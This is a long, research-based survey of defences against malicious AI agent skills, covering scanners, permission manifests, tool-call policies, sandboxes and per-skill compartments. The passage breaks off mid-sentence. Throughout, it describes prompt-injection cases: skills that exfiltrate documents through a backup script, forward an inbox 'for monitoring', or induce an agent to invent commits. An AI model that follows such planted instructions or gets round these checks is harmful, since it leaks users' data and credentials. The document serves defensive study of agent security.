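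Zhuang and colleagues compared six scanners. The best existing one, which combines fixed rules with a language model, flagged 50 of the 91 malicious skills and 4 of the 50 harmless ones. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, flagged none of either. The researchers' own language-model reviewer flagged 80 malicious skills and 2 harmless ones. But they wrote the reviewer's instructions and also made 81 of the 91 malicious skills, by adding attacks to popular harmless skills, so the reviewer may be unusually good at catching these attacks.

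SkillsMetric's results also depend on the sample. In a test on 2,000 harmless and 266 purpose-made malicious skills, it had a recall of 62.4% and a precision of 63.4%, which implies that it flagged about 96 harmless skills, or 4.8%. That is almost three times the 1.75% it flagged in the survey of published skills. The test included the scripts of 400 harmless skills, while the survey included none, which may explain much of the gap.

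A scanner that uses a language model can even give different verdicts on the same skill from one run to the next. Yang, Ying and colleagues ran four of these scanners three times each with Qwen3.6. On skills from the set of 157, AI-Infra-Guard's verdict changed between runs for 64.3% and Skill Scanner's for 16.3%. The overall accuracy of most scanners barely changed, because changes in one direction mostly cancelled out changes in the other. A developer looking at only one report would not see this instability.

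### Do closer reading and test runs solve the problem?

Some researchers reply that false positives come mainly from scanners that only match patterns, and that a pipeline that gathers more evidence can be precise. Truong-Le and colleagues built one with three layers. First, fixed rules produce findings, which count only as supporting evidence. An agent then works through the skill in a sandbox, carrying out the safe steps and recording the dangerous ones without performing them. Finally, a language model weighs the findings and the record against the skill's purpose.

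The pipeline also checks where each piece of evidence came from. If the agent in the sandbox reports that it refused to send credentials, the pipeline looks for a matching instruction in the skill's files, because the report alone doesn't show that the skill contains one. This check should prevent some of the false alarms that security vocabulary causes.

On 140 skills set aside for testing, the pipeline caught 68 of 80 malicious skills and flagged 5 of 60 harmless ones, for a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.85. Skill Scanner with its language model had the same recall but flagged 40 of the 60 harmless skills. The researchers also tested their pipeline with parts removed. Its F1 score was 0.70 when the model had only the skill's contents, 0.85 when it also had the record of the test run, and 0.89 when it had the fixed rules' findings as well. This is good evidence that test runs help,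 at least on these skills.

The precision of 0.93 comes from a sample in which 57% of the skills were malicious. If only 0.16% were malicious, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 1.6%. The sample also included only 60 harmless skills, which is too few to measure the false-positive rate well. The scanner wrongly flagged five of them, which is consistent with a true rate between about 3% and 18%. The false-positive rate on a marketplace could be lower if the 60 skills were harder to judge than average.

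Liu and colleagues report an even higher precision, 99.6%, for their combination of pattern searches, test runs and review. They measured it on 150 of their confirmed malicious skills and 150 harmless ones chosen from those that had matched no suspicious pattern in the first stage. A skill like release-notes, which reads a token and contacts a server, would probably have matched a pattern and been excluded from the harmless half. The figure therefore doesn't show how well the pipeline handles the cases that scanners usually get wrong.

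Better instructions to the model can also reduce false positives. Yang, Ying and colleagues revised skill-vetter's instructions to address the mistakes they had found, then tested it on skills they hadn't used before. In one dataset of 150 malicious and 150 harmless skills, the average number of false positives with GPT-5.4 fell from 66 to 9, and misses fell from 11 to 6. The revision improved the F1 score in eight of nine combinations of dataset and model. The skills themselves hadn't changed, so many of the earlier false positives must have come from how the model approached the review. The false positive rate in that dataset was still 6%, about fifty times the rate needed for half the warnings to be correct when 0.16% of skills are malicious.

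These error rates matter less if a warning leads to a review instead of an automatic block. At SkillGate's rates, the collection of 98,380 skills would produce about 1,230 warnings, about 120 of them for malicious skills. Liu and colleagues' two reviewers worked through 762 suspects, so a marketplace could probably review 1,230. A developer installing a skill doesn't have a review team, and if nine in ten warnings are false, she may reasonably learn to ignore them.

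A reviewer could also report what a skill does without calling it malicious or safe. For release-notes, the reviewer might report that the script reads one chat token and sends it to the server named in the user's settings. The developer could check that against her own settings more easily than she could assess a verdict of "high risk".

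## Can a permission list be derived from a skill's text?

A reviewer's description of what a skill does contains most of a permission list, even without a verdict on whether the skill is safe or malicious. The description still has to be turned into rules that a program can check, so that "posts the notes to the team" becomes a particular action on a particular server. If a language model could do this reliably, marketplaces wouldn't have to wait for authors to fill in manifests.

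### SkillGuard's vocabulary

SkillGuard, the Android-inspired system by Pan and colleagues, generates a manifest for each skill and checks the agent's tool calls against it. The paper first appeared in June 2026. The latest version, dated 13 July, has a new subtitle, *A Permission-Centric Framework for Agent Skill Security*, and reports new experiments, so its results differ from those in the June version.

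A manifest needs a fixed set of terms, so the researchers drew up a list of protected objects, the things a skill might act on. The June version has 21 of them in eight groups: storage, code repositories, network, execution, hardware, system settings, secrets, and the agent's own surroundings, such as subagents and outside text loaded into the context. Each object has its own permissions, and each permission has a protection level. These are the ones closest to the release-notes skill:

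| Protected object | Permission | Level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commit | Read | Normal |
| Commit | Push to a remote repository | System |
| Web | Fetch a page | Normal |
| Web | Post data | Dangerous |
| External API | Call | System |
| Environment variable | Read | Normal |
| Secret, such as an API key | Read | Redact |

The last two rows overlap on the developer's laptop because the chat token is stored in an environment variable. SkillGuard treats a token as a secret wherever it is stored, so whoever writes the manifest has to recognise that a variable holds a token, often from its name alone.

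### The manifest and the check

Each manifest entry names a capability and one of three effects: "allow", "deny" or "confirm", which makes SkillGuard ask the user. An entry can also carry constraints, such as staying inside the workspace, using only listed resources or avoiding certain command patterns. For release-notes, one entry might look like this:

```json
{
  "capability": "external_api.call",
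  "effect": "confirm",
  "constraints": {"resource_scope": ["<the team's chat server>"]},
  "fallback_msg": "Post the release notes to the team?"
}
```

The placeholder stands for a detail that SKILL.md doesn't contain.

In Claude Code, SkillGuard runs as a set of hooks, programs that the agent software calls at fixed points. The main one runs before every tool call:

1. It translates the call into a capability, so that the same manifest can work in products whose tools have different names.
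2. It looks for a matching entry in the session's policy, which combines the workspace's defaults, the manifests of the loaded skills and whatever the user has already approved.
3. It applies the effect. If the effect is "confirm", the user can allow the action once, allow it for the session or refuse.
4. If the call is a shell command and has passed so far, a second language model reads the command and any workspace scripts it refers to. This model can only read. It lists the capabilities that the command would use, and SkillGuard checks each of them against the policy. If the analysis fails, SkillGuard blocks the command.
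5. It records the decision and the reason in a log.

Without step 4, permission to use the shell would cover nearly everything. But in that step the model predicts what a script will do, and it would have little to read if the script downloaded more code when it started. An operating system could check which files and addresses the script actually uses.

Pan and colleagues give three different accounts of what SkillGuard does when no entry matches. In one passage it prompts the user, in another it blocks the call, and in a third it falls back to "a weaker default policy". In the June attack tests, it blocked the call.

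### One document skill, blocked twice

One of the test skills edits Word documents. The attacked copy also tells the agent to run a script called `file_backup.py` after each edit. The skill's manifest allows shell commands because the agent needs them to work with the document's internal files, so a check for shell permission alone would let the script run. SkillGuard's second model reads the script and finds that it posts data to an outside server. The manifest has no entry for posting to the web, so SkillGuard blocks the command before the script starts, and the document stays on the machine.

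In another test, the user asked the agent to add a paragraph to a document. The agent made the edit correctly but couldn't repack the file. The skill's repacking script, `pack.py`, starts an office program to validate the document and deletes the output if validation fails. Both actions need permissions that the manifest didn't list, because the generator had read only SKILL.md.

SkillGuard stopped both scripts because each needed a capability that was not on the list. It could not distinguish the script that was stealing a document from the one that was checking a document. Protection and false alarms both depend on how completely the list describes what the legitimate skill does.

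### How much do skills name?

For the July version, Pan and colleagues examined 1,260 real skills and found that their vocabulary covered 99.93% of the protected objects they observed. But 476 of the skills (38%) named no concrete resource, so they had no objects to cover and didn't affect the percentage.

The June survey used 315 skills, five chosen at random from each of 63 marketplace categories. Two researchers read each skill and marked only the instructions that told the agent to act on a specific resource, leaving out general advice. They found no such instructions in 96 skills. In the other 219, source code and files made up 56% of the resource mentions, and secrets under 3%.

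Broad categories make high coverage easier to reach. Any document on the laptop counts as a file, and any online service with a programming interface counts as an external API. The 99.93% coverage is good evidence that the vocabulary has a term for almost everything skills mention, but a derived permission list also has to identify the particular file or service.

The 476 skills are a harder problem. Some presumably contain only advice, such as how to word an apology to a customer, and need no access. Others may need access that their authors assumed but didn't mention. For these, a generator can leave the list empty, which could block the skill's work, or add whatever similar skills usually need. In the second case, the list comes from the model's general knowledge rather than from the skill's text.

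### Errors in the generated manifests

The June version tested the generator on 23 clean skills from SkillInject, a benchmark that pairs ordinary skills with attacked copies. Two of the researchers wrote a reference manifest for each skill, with 171 entries in total. The generator produced 166 of these entries, missed 5 and added 28 that were not in the references, for a precision of 85.6%, a recall of 97.1% and an F1 score of 91.0%.

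The references averaged 7.4 entries per skill, which fits 171 entries over 23 skills. The July version gives the same total and average for 50 skills, but the average would then be 3.4, so both numbers were probably left over from the June version.

The generator looks less accurate when its errors are counted by skill. Thirteen of the 23 manifests contained at least one permission the skill didn't need, and four lacked one the skill did need. The unneeded permissions typically came from operations that an author had mentioned in passing. For example, if the release-notes skill contained the sentence "some teams also publish these on their website", a generator might add permission to publish.

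The high recall also depends on the references, which the researchers wrote from SKILL.md, the same file the generator used. If neither considered the code of `pack.py`, a manifest that omits the permissions `pack.py` needs would still count as complete. The 97.1% therefore measures agreement with careful readers of the instructions, and recall against all the permissions the skills need at run time could be lower.

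The generator assigned the right effect to all 166 matching entries, but this is weak evidence of good judgment because the convention was to mark every permission "confirm". It set the constraints correctly for 164 entries. In the other two, it failed to limit the permission to the workspace. The score doesn't separate easy constraints, such as the workspace limit, from hard ones, such as which server a skill may contact.

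Pan and colleagues consider it safer to add an unneeded permission than to omit a needed one, because the extra permission only causes another prompt. That is true if the user considers the prompt carefully. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a vendor whose users approved 93% of the permission prompts from its coding agent. The paper doesn't treat this as a measure of carelessness, and many of the requests were probably reasonable. Still, people who approve nearly everything are unlikely to catch many of a generator's mistakes, especially when most entries ask for confirmation.

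The June experiments ran unattended, with each "confirm" prompt approved automatically, so an unneeded entry in the manifest permitted the action. A real user might have refused some of the attacks, so SkillGuard could do better in practice, although the improvement might be small given the 93%.

### What it did against attacks

Attacks in SkillInject are either contextual injections, which blend the harmful instruction into the skill's ordinary text, or obvious injections, where the instruction stands apart from that text. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

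| Version and type of attack | Without SkillGuard | With SkillGuard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June, contextual | 32.4% (45 of 139) | 23.0% (32 of 139) |
| June, obvious | 25.6% (46 of 180) | 16.7% (30 of 180) |
| July, contextual | 35.3% | 20.7% |
| July, obvious | 36.7% | 18.0% |

In the July tests, SkillGuard reduced successful contextual attacks by about two-fifths and obvious ones by half. About one attack in five still worked. The June reductions were smaller. An agent can behave differently from one run to the next, so chance may explain part of a difference of 13 attacks in 139. The June tests also used only one model, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro running in Claude Code.

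In one of the attacks that still worked, an email skill told the agent to forward every message in the inbox to an outside address "for monitoring". Forwarding uses the same permissions that the skill normally needs to send email. Pan and colleagues suggest adding a check on whether an action fits the user's task, but such checks also make mistakes. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* cites a classifier that Anthropic uses to judge proposed actions, which missed 17% of 52 examples where an agent had gone too far.

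A manifest that limited sending to addresses in the user's contacts might have stopped the email attack without requiring a judgment about the task. But it would also have blocked legitimate messages to new customers, and the skill's text contains no basis for choosing between this limit and a looser one.

### What it cost

How much SkillGuard hinders ordinary work varies greatly between the reported tests. In June, the agent completed 60 of 69 legitimate tasks without SkillGuard and 59 with it. In July, the success rate of Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, fell from 97.6% to 78.0% with SkillGuard. Losing about one in five of the tasks the agent would otherwise complete would probably lead many developers to switch SkillGuard off. Codex does much of its work through shell commands, so errors by the second model may have mattered more in the July test, but this is only a guess.

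SkillGuard also increases the number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) used in each run. In the June tests, the median run used 267,000 tokens with SkillGuard and 221,000 without it. The second model accounted for much of the difference. The main agent also used more tokens because it had to find another approach whenever SkillGuard blocked a command.

The median run time nevertheless fell from 438 to 345 seconds. Pan and colleagues explain that an agent stopped partway through an attack often finishes early. These runs used attacked skills, so a user with harmless skills shouldn't expect the same saving.

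In Pan and colleagues' most striking example, an agent was asked to summarise recent commits in a folder that contained no repository. Without SkillGuard, the agent followed an injected instruction to create one, invented seven commits and took 1,184 seconds. With SkillGuard, it noticed that the repository was missing and stopped after 80 seconds. Pan and colleagues credit the skill's declared permissions with keeping the agent on task, but they describe no blocked call in that run, so the agent may have just made a better choice that time.

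### The lists came from clean copies

These attack results depend on a safe version of each attacked skill, which users rarely have. SkillGuard's manifest for each skill came from that version, so it listed what the skill should do without the attacker's changes. Someone who finds a new skill on a marketplace has only one copy and doesn't know whether it is clean.

It is also unclear to what extent the July results test derived lists. The June version used generated manifests. The July version describes its reference manifests as hand-written but calls them "generated" in its results. If people wrote them, the fall in attacks shows that enforcing a good list helps, but does not show whether a model can produce one.

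A generator that reads a skill modified by an attacker may list the permissions the attack needs. Suppose the attacker's copy of the document skill includes an instruction to upload a backup after every edit. An accurate generator would list permission to send that data. The more faithfully a generator follows the text, the more likely it is to include permissions for the attacker's additions. Pan and colleagues' tests don't measure how often this would happen.

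Their proposed remedy for the `pack.py` failure, having the generator analyse scripts as well as SKILL.md, could make this worse. The generator would find the permissions that `pack.py` needs, which would reduce false alarms for honest skills, but the list would also become more permissive for malicious ones. If the generator read the attacked copy, it would find that `file_backup.py` posts data to the web and add web access to the list. If it read only an instruction to run the backup script, it might list the shell and nothing else, and SkillGuard's second model would still catch the script.

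A clean copy is more likely to exist when a skill that people already trust receives an update. Pan and colleagues include malicious updates in the attacks they consider. A marketplace could compare the two versions' permission lists and hold back any update that adds permissions. If the new version of a document editor needed permission to post data, a reviewer would have a specific change to examine. The comparison wouldn't have helped against ClawHavoc, whose skills were malicious from the start.

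A permission list derived from an untrusted copy of a skill can still help by describing what the skill does. A person who sees that a document editor sends data may wonder why it needs to, even though the generator listed the permission without flagging it. The list for the attacked email skill would not raise suspicion, because it would look like the list for any other email skill.

### Learning from many skills

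*From Procedures to Permissions* uses skills as training material instead of deriving a manifest for each one. It studies agents that pass parts of a job to subagents, which are separate runs of a model with their own instructions. The main agent decides which files and tools each subagent gets, and it often gives access to a whole folder when one file would do. Records of successful runs don't correct this, but a skill's procedure might, since it often names the files and tools for each step.

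The training examples came from a four-part process:

1. A language model, GLM-5.2, read a skill and invented a task of five to twelve steps, along with the input files. For each step meant for a subagent, it listed the smallest set of files and tools that it thought would suffice.
2. An agent carried out the task with these steps as a guide. Some files were available only to subagents, so a bad choice of permissions could make a step fail.
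3. A model acting as judge discarded bad runs. Of 4,413 runs, 2,871 passed.
4. The researchers trained two Qwen models on the remaining runs. They removed the step-by-step guide, so the models had to learn to infer permissions from the task.

They then tested the models on ClawArena-Team, a separate benchmark for managing subagents. In the table, precision is the share of granted permissions that the subagent needed.

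| Model | Tool precision | File precision | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, before | 59.9% | 35.4% | 45.0% |
| After training | 73.3% | 59.5% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, before | 48.1% | 21.7% | 38.8% |
| After training | 57.3% | 43.9% | 45.0% |

A model could score high on precision by granting almost nothing. But the trained models also completed more tasks, so they don't seem to have become precise by withholding what subagents needed. In one test, a subagent had to compare two satellite images. The original model gave it the whole image folder and three tools, while the trained model gave it the two images, a small data file and one reading tool.

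The procedures seem to account for much of the improvement. When the researchers withheld the step-by-step guide from the agent that produced the training runs, the larger model's file precision reached only 38.3%, barely above its starting 35.4%. When they deleted the permissions from the training runs but kept everything else, precision fell to 27.0%. The model had apparently learned from those examples to delegate work without setting limits.

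These results suggest that skill texts contain usable information about access, but the permissions in the training data weren't tested to see whether fewer would have worked. GLM-5.2 proposed what was meant to be the smallest set for each step, and the judge checked only the result, the handling of protected files, whether the run looked natural and whether the agent had used the skill. Even after training, roughly two in five of the larger model's file permissions were unnecessary.

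The permissions are also simpler than those a skill manifest would need. They cover files and six tools, including the shell, but don't name hosts or credentials. GLM-5.2 also knew the names of the input files when it chose the permissions, because it had invented the files, whereas the author of release-notes had never seen the laptops her skill would run on.

### How well do agents set permissions without this training?

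*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes AuthBench, a benchmark that tests whether coding agents can work out the limits of a task before they start it. The agents both requested permissions they didn't need and omitted ones they did. A general instruction to be more cautious could therefore reduce the unneeded permissions but make the omissions worse.

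*Beyond OAuth* (2026) uses a different benchmark, also called AuthBench, to test whether a system stops calls that the user's task doesn't cover. It consists of 100 user tasks and 634 adversarial calls. The test also covers the details of a call, such as the amount of a bank transfer. When the system blocks a call, it prompts the user instead of refusing outright.

Agents also choose more powerful tools than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, where six chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases although a weaker one would have been enough. The same models might well show this preference when writing permission lists.

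*MiniScope* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for enforcing least privilege on agents that call tools. With a skill, the model would first have to work out from the prose which operations the agent will perform.

### A list for release-notes

Suppose a generator receives the version of release-notes that lists two git commands and has no scripts. It can use the description, the note that the skill requires "git and access to the team's chat service", the two commands, and a page of advice on wording. A cautious list might look like this:

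| Entry | Effect | Basis in the file | What requires a guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run `git describe` and `git log` | Allow | Both are in allowed-tools | Nothing, if the skill works on the current repository |
| Read the full text of the changes | Confirm | "from the commits" | Whether the commit messages are enough |
| Read linked issues | Deny | None | Whether good notes need them |
| Save the notes to a file | Confirm | "write release notes" | Whether the team wants a file, and where |
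| Read one chat token | Confirm | "access to the team's chat service" | Which variable holds it, and what the token permits |
| Contact the chat server | Confirm | The same note | The server's address |
| Post in one channel | Confirm | "share them with the team" | Which channel, and who can read it |
| Publish a release page | Deny | None | Whether the team counts this as sharing |

Seven of the eight entries require at least one guess. The eighth still needs care because `git log` has an option that writes to a file. SkillGuard's constraint on command patterns could block that option, but only if the generator had information about it.

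The capabilities a skill needs are fairly easy to infer from its text. Most models would infer that a skill that shares notes through a chat service needs network access and a token. The specific server, token and channel are less certain, and a permission list that doesn't name them allows the agent to call any external API with any secret.

Some of the missing details are facts about the laptop. Software could look for the chat server's address in the developer's settings and ask her to confirm it. It could also ask once which channel the team uses for releases. It would then generate the list at installation by asking her a few questions based on the skill's text. Her answers wouldn't determine whether to post on a given day, since that depends on her request.

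Other guesses can be tested. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a tool that extracts the requested permissions from a code repository's rules for coding agents. Like SkillScope, it compares two runs of the same task, but it removes a permission without changing the rule's wording, because deleting the instruction too would change what the agent was trying to do. If the result still passes the project's functional tests, the agent didn't need that permission.

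Applied to release-notes, this method could show whether the agent can write acceptable notes without reading the linked issues. Someone would first have to define "acceptable" in a way that a program can test, which is harder for prose than for code. They could test the posting step on a practice chat server, but no such test can show whether the people in a particular channel are the developer's colleagues.

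There may also be more than one correct list. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that a task can have several minimal sets of permissions, each sufficient and none contained in another. The release-notes agent could share its work by posting it to a chat, which requires network access and a token, or by saving it in a folder that the whole team can read, which requires permission to write outside the repository. Each method would fail if any of its permissions were removed, and the method with fewer permissions isn't necessarily safer.

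The paper finds no standard rule for choosing between such lists and recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the permissions. The developer could probably choose between a chat post and a shared folder in a few seconds, because she knows who can open the folder.

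## Where can a limit on one skill be enforced when skills share an agent?

Suppose the developer's permission list for release-notes allows posting to the chat server. She also uses a second skill, customer-digest, which reads a folder of support tickets and writes a summary on her laptop, so it doesn't need the network. Enforcing each skill's own list would mean blocking access to the chat server when the agent is working from customer-digest and allowing it when the agent is working from release-notes, but the agent often works from both.

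### Why a command can't be traced to a skill

After loading both skills, the agent runs a command that posts a paragraph to the chat server. The operating system can identify the developer's account, the program and the server's address. The agent software has the text of the command and the name of the tool, the shell. Neither records which skill prompted the command, because the model wrote it from everything in its context: both skills, the developer's messages and the output of earlier commands.

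The agent software could attribute every command to the most recently loaded skill, but text from an older skill is still in the context and may have prompted the command. It could also ask the model to name the responsible skill, but a malicious skill would be trying to influence the model. Sometimes more than one skill is responsible. If customer-digest includes an instruction to keep colleagues informed and release-notes specifies where colleagues talk, both skills contributed to the post.

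Claude Code's allowed-tools grant avoids the question, because it covers any matching command during the turn, whichever skill's text led to it.

### What each kind of limit can check

| Where the limit sits | What it can check | What it misses | Can it tell skills apart? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions to the model | The meaning of the request and of every loaded skill | Nothing forces the model to comply | It can try, but unreliably |
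| A check on each tool call | The tool's name and arguments | What a command does after it starts | Not from the call alone |
| Operating-system limits on commands | Files and connections, including those of child processes | The purpose of an action, and tools that run outside the limits | No |
| A separate process or module for each tool | Files and connections, tool by tool | Which instructions led to the call | Only if the skill brings its own code |
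| A subagent with its own context and tools | Everything done while one skill is loaded | What the main agent does with the result | Yes, if it loads only one skill |
| A sandbox around the whole agent | All the agent's files and connections | Anything that one skill does to another inside | No |

Only the model can weigh what the developer asked for against what each skill is meant to do. But text added to the context later can override any security guidance given to the model, as Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues note in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). The other kinds of limit therefore have to work even when the model misbehaves.

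### Checking each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks every tool call against a list of rules before the call runs. A rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. For example, a rule can allow a Slack message only if the recipient is alice. Progent applies the rules that forbid calls before the rules that allow them, and blocks any call that matches no rule.

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Let A(P) be the set of calls that a policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically if

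A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that it allows nothing new. Any other change needs approval. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold, makes this comparison, so a manipulated model can't pass off a wider policy as a narrower one.

In the researchers' example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice emailed. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack, so the model proposes adding three tools, which someone has to approve. When the agent learns that the user's Slack name is alice, Progent automatically narrows the Slack rule to that recipient. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if this leads the model to propose a rule that allows sending email, the proposal counts as an expansion, which the approver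 can refuse.

Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of such hidden instructions, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. In these tests, Shi and colleagues had every expansion approved, to represent a careless user, so the low rates come from the policies the model wrote, not from the refusal step. The first policy alone reduced AgentDojo's rate to 2.5%. The refusal step may add protection when the approver is more careful, and it needn't be a heavy burden, since only 6% of the policy updates on AgentDojo required approval.

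Progent treats the user's request as trusted and tool output as untrusted. A skill's text fits neither category well, because the user chose the skill but a stranger wrote it. If Progent treated the text as part of the request, a malicious skill could influence the initial policy. Treating it as tool output seems safer, but someone would then have to approve each permission the skill needs beyond the request. Either way, Progent's rules refer to tools and arguments, not skills, so a rule that lets release-notes post to the chat server also allows a post prompted by customer-digest.

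*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that people make mistakes when they write such policies by hand, and that Progent's updates depend on a language model to filter out malicious instructions. The solver reduces the second problem, as long as the approver refuses bad expansions.

Shell commands are harder to check. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, observe that checking a tool's parameters doesn't control child processes the tool starts. For example, the arguments in a call to `./post.sh` don't show which files the script reads or where it sends them. They also criticise checks that run in the same process as the agent, because the agent and its policy then share a trust boundary.

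### Operating-system limits in Claude Code and Codex

An operating system can check what `post.sh` does while it runs. In Claude Code, the user can turn on a sandbox for shell commands with `/sandbox`. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* presents it as an alternative to asking permission for each command, with boundaries that the user sets in advance. The sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, two tools that restrict what a process can reach. Commands connect to the network through a proxy outside the sandbox, which passes traffic only to approved domains. Anthropic notes that every child process inherits the same restrictions, so `post.sh` can't escape them by starting another program.

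Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why the sandbox needs both file and network limits. Without network limits, a manipulated agent could send out the user's SSH keys. Without file limits, it could easily escape the sandbox and gain network access.

This sandbox covers the commands that Claude Code runs through its shell tools. To confine the built-in tools, MCP servers and hooks as well, Anthropic advises running the whole Claude Code process inside its separate sandbox runtime or a container. The runtime uses the same operating-system mechanisms as this sandbox.

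Codex also combines a sandbox with approval rules (OpenAI, *Agent approvals & security*). The sandbox mode determines what a command can do, and the approval policy determines when Codex must ask first, for example before it leaves the sandbox or uses the network. Willison (2025) found in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* that commands could write only to directories the user had approved. On macOS, Codex used Seatbelt, and on Linux it used Landlock and seccomp, kernel features that restrict file access and system calls. By May 2026, Codex also used bubblewrap and Windows access-control lists, according to Vaughan (2026) in *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals*.

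In both products, these limits apply to the session. According to OpenAI, users set defaults in Codex's configuration file and can switch modes partway through a session with the `/permissions` command. The sandbox settings documented for either product don't depend on which skill prompted a command. If the developer opens the network for release-notes, commands prompted by customer-digest can use it too.

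She can turn a session limit into a skill limit by giving each skill its own session. Customer-digest could run with the network off, and release-notes could run in a second session that can reach only the chat server. This requires no new software, but she has to remember to do it, and she can no longer use both skills in one request. The sessions would also still share a disk, so if customer-digest saved its summary in the repository, release-notes could read it and post it.

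Like other access controls, these limits can't evaluate content. Zou and colleagues give the example of a permitted file write whose text came from a poisoned memory entry.

### Giving each tool or skill its own compartment

Pirch and colleagues tested how well different compartments work in practice. They ran 16 attacks against OpenClaw and three similar agents. They mostly used the recommended default settings and counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of up to three trials.

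When the agent calls tools directly, IronClaw runs each one as a WebAssembly module, a program that can only use what its host provides. The module can access the workspace and approved web addresses. Tools that run through an MCP server don't get this protection. NemoClaw instead puts an entire OpenClaw agent in a container with filtered network access.

| Agent | Approach | Attacks that worked | Attacks that failed | Not applicable |
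| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenClaw | No sandbox by default | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | Sandbox around the whole agent | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| IronClaw | A module for each tool | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | Small code base, with its optional sandbox on | 7 | 8 | 1 |

These counts aren't a ranking, partly because IronClaw lacks some of the features that the attacks target. In one attack, a skill written by the researchers read another skill's private log file. This worked on every agent where they could try it, including NemoClaw. NemoClaw's container stopped attackers from harvesting stored credentials and changing the agent's configuration, but it didn't isolate the skills inside it from each other. The study excluded coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which might have done better or worse.

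Running each tool in its own module, like using AgentBound's containers, separates skills only if the skills bring their own code. If the customer-digest skill is only text, the agent could read the tickets with a general file tool and later post them with a general messaging tool, without either tool exceeding its limits.

For text, Pirch and colleagues suggest running each skill in a fresh context with narrowly defined capabilities. None of the four agents did this. For example, the main agent could give the tickets to a subagent that has loaded only customer-digest and has no network tool. While that subagent runs, every call it makes can be attributed to customer-digest.

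The subagent's summary still enters the main agent's context, and it may contain private details from the tickets or an instruction the skill's author planted. Pirch and colleagues propose cleaning such outputs and labelling where they came from. The subagent would also need its own view of the disk, since a fresh context doesn't stop a shell command from reading another skill's files. The skill would not see anything the developer had said earlier in the conversation unless the main agent passed it on.

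*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) proposes a more radical compartment. An agent would declare the files, domains and outputs its task needs, and the system would build an environment containing only those. If the agent declared no network access, the environment would have no function for opening a connection. A gateway outside the environment would hold the access tokens and offer specific actions, such as sending a message. Giving each skill its own compartment of this kind would enforce that skill's permission list very strictly. But this requires a new operating-system layer, and the paper leaves much of the engineering unresolved.

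### How two safe skills can form an unsafe pair

Even if every skill kept to its own list, two lists together could give the session a path for data to leave that neither gives alone. Let Cap(A) be the set of capabilities that skill A has, and suppose a marketplace forbids any skill that can both read files and send data out:

- Cap(A) = {read files}, so A passes.
- Cap(B) = {send data}, so B passes.
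- Cap(A) ∪ Cap(B) = {read files, send data}, which the rule forbids.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, measured how often two ClawHub skills match a forbidden combination of capabilities together when neither does alone. They tried to download 5,128 skills and obtained 1,520. A program searched each skill's text and code for signs of eight capabilities, then compared the results with ten forbidden combinations, such as reading credentials and sending data. Alone, 869 skills (57%) matched at least one combination. The remaining 651 form 211,575 pairs, of which 47,075 (22.25%) matched a forbidden combination.

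Most of the matches were false alarms. A pair can match several combinations, and there were 78,878 matches. The researchers checked 200 of them, 20 for each combination. Two language models classified each one, and a person made the final decision. After weighting for how common each combination was, the researchers estimated that 18.2% of the matches were real risks (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%), or about 14,400 matches. They estimated that about 4% of pairs were real risks, assuming that a pair's matches are either all real or all false.

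The 18.2% estimate depends heavily on a few decisions. Matches for reading files and sending data make up 43% of the total, but the reviewer judged only 2 of the 20 sampled to be real. One more would have raised the overall estimate by about two percentage points. The only reviewer had also seen the models' verdicts first. The capability search was crude and could treat a phrase such as "no API keys needed" as evidence that a skill uses credentials.

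Wang and colleagues also tested whether models act on a dangerous pair of skills. They gave each model two skills that together provided the capabilities to download and run a script, and asked it to do both. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued the download command in all 39 trials and the run command in 36. In a smaller test of nine trials per model, Sonnet 4.6 always refused, while Opus 4.7 issued the download command eight times but never tried to run the script.

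These trials don't show that the pair caused the behavior. In a control with six other models, the researchers kept the request the same and changed only the skills:

| Skills present | Responses that complied |
| --- | --- |
| None | 17 of 18 |
| The dangerous pair | 11 of 18 |
| An unrelated pair | 12 of 18 |

The models complied most often with no skills installed, so the explicit request seems to have mattered more than the pair of skills. The control measured only the models' written responses and didn't include Haiku. The result still makes sense, because an agent with a shell and a network connection can download and run a script without any skill installed. In such a session, the union of two skills' capabilities describes what their instructions are likely to use. It determines what the agent can access only if the platform grants permissions skill by skill.

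The researchers propose a check at installation. If a new skill completes a forbidden combination that the installed skills didn't already have, the checker issues a warning, or blocks the installation in the most serious cases. The check takes less than a millisecond. But many skills have a whole forbidden combination by themselves, and once one of them is installed, the check won't warn about later skills that add to that combination. It could also produce many false alarms. Ten randomly chosen skills that are safe on their own form 45 pairs. At the study's rates, about ten of those pairs would match a forbidden combination, but only about two would be real risks.

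### Following the data instead of the skill

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, avoid the attribution problem by attaching limits to data. Each value has a budget, the set of destinations it may still reach. When a tool t combines the values x₁ to xₖ into a result y, the budget of y is

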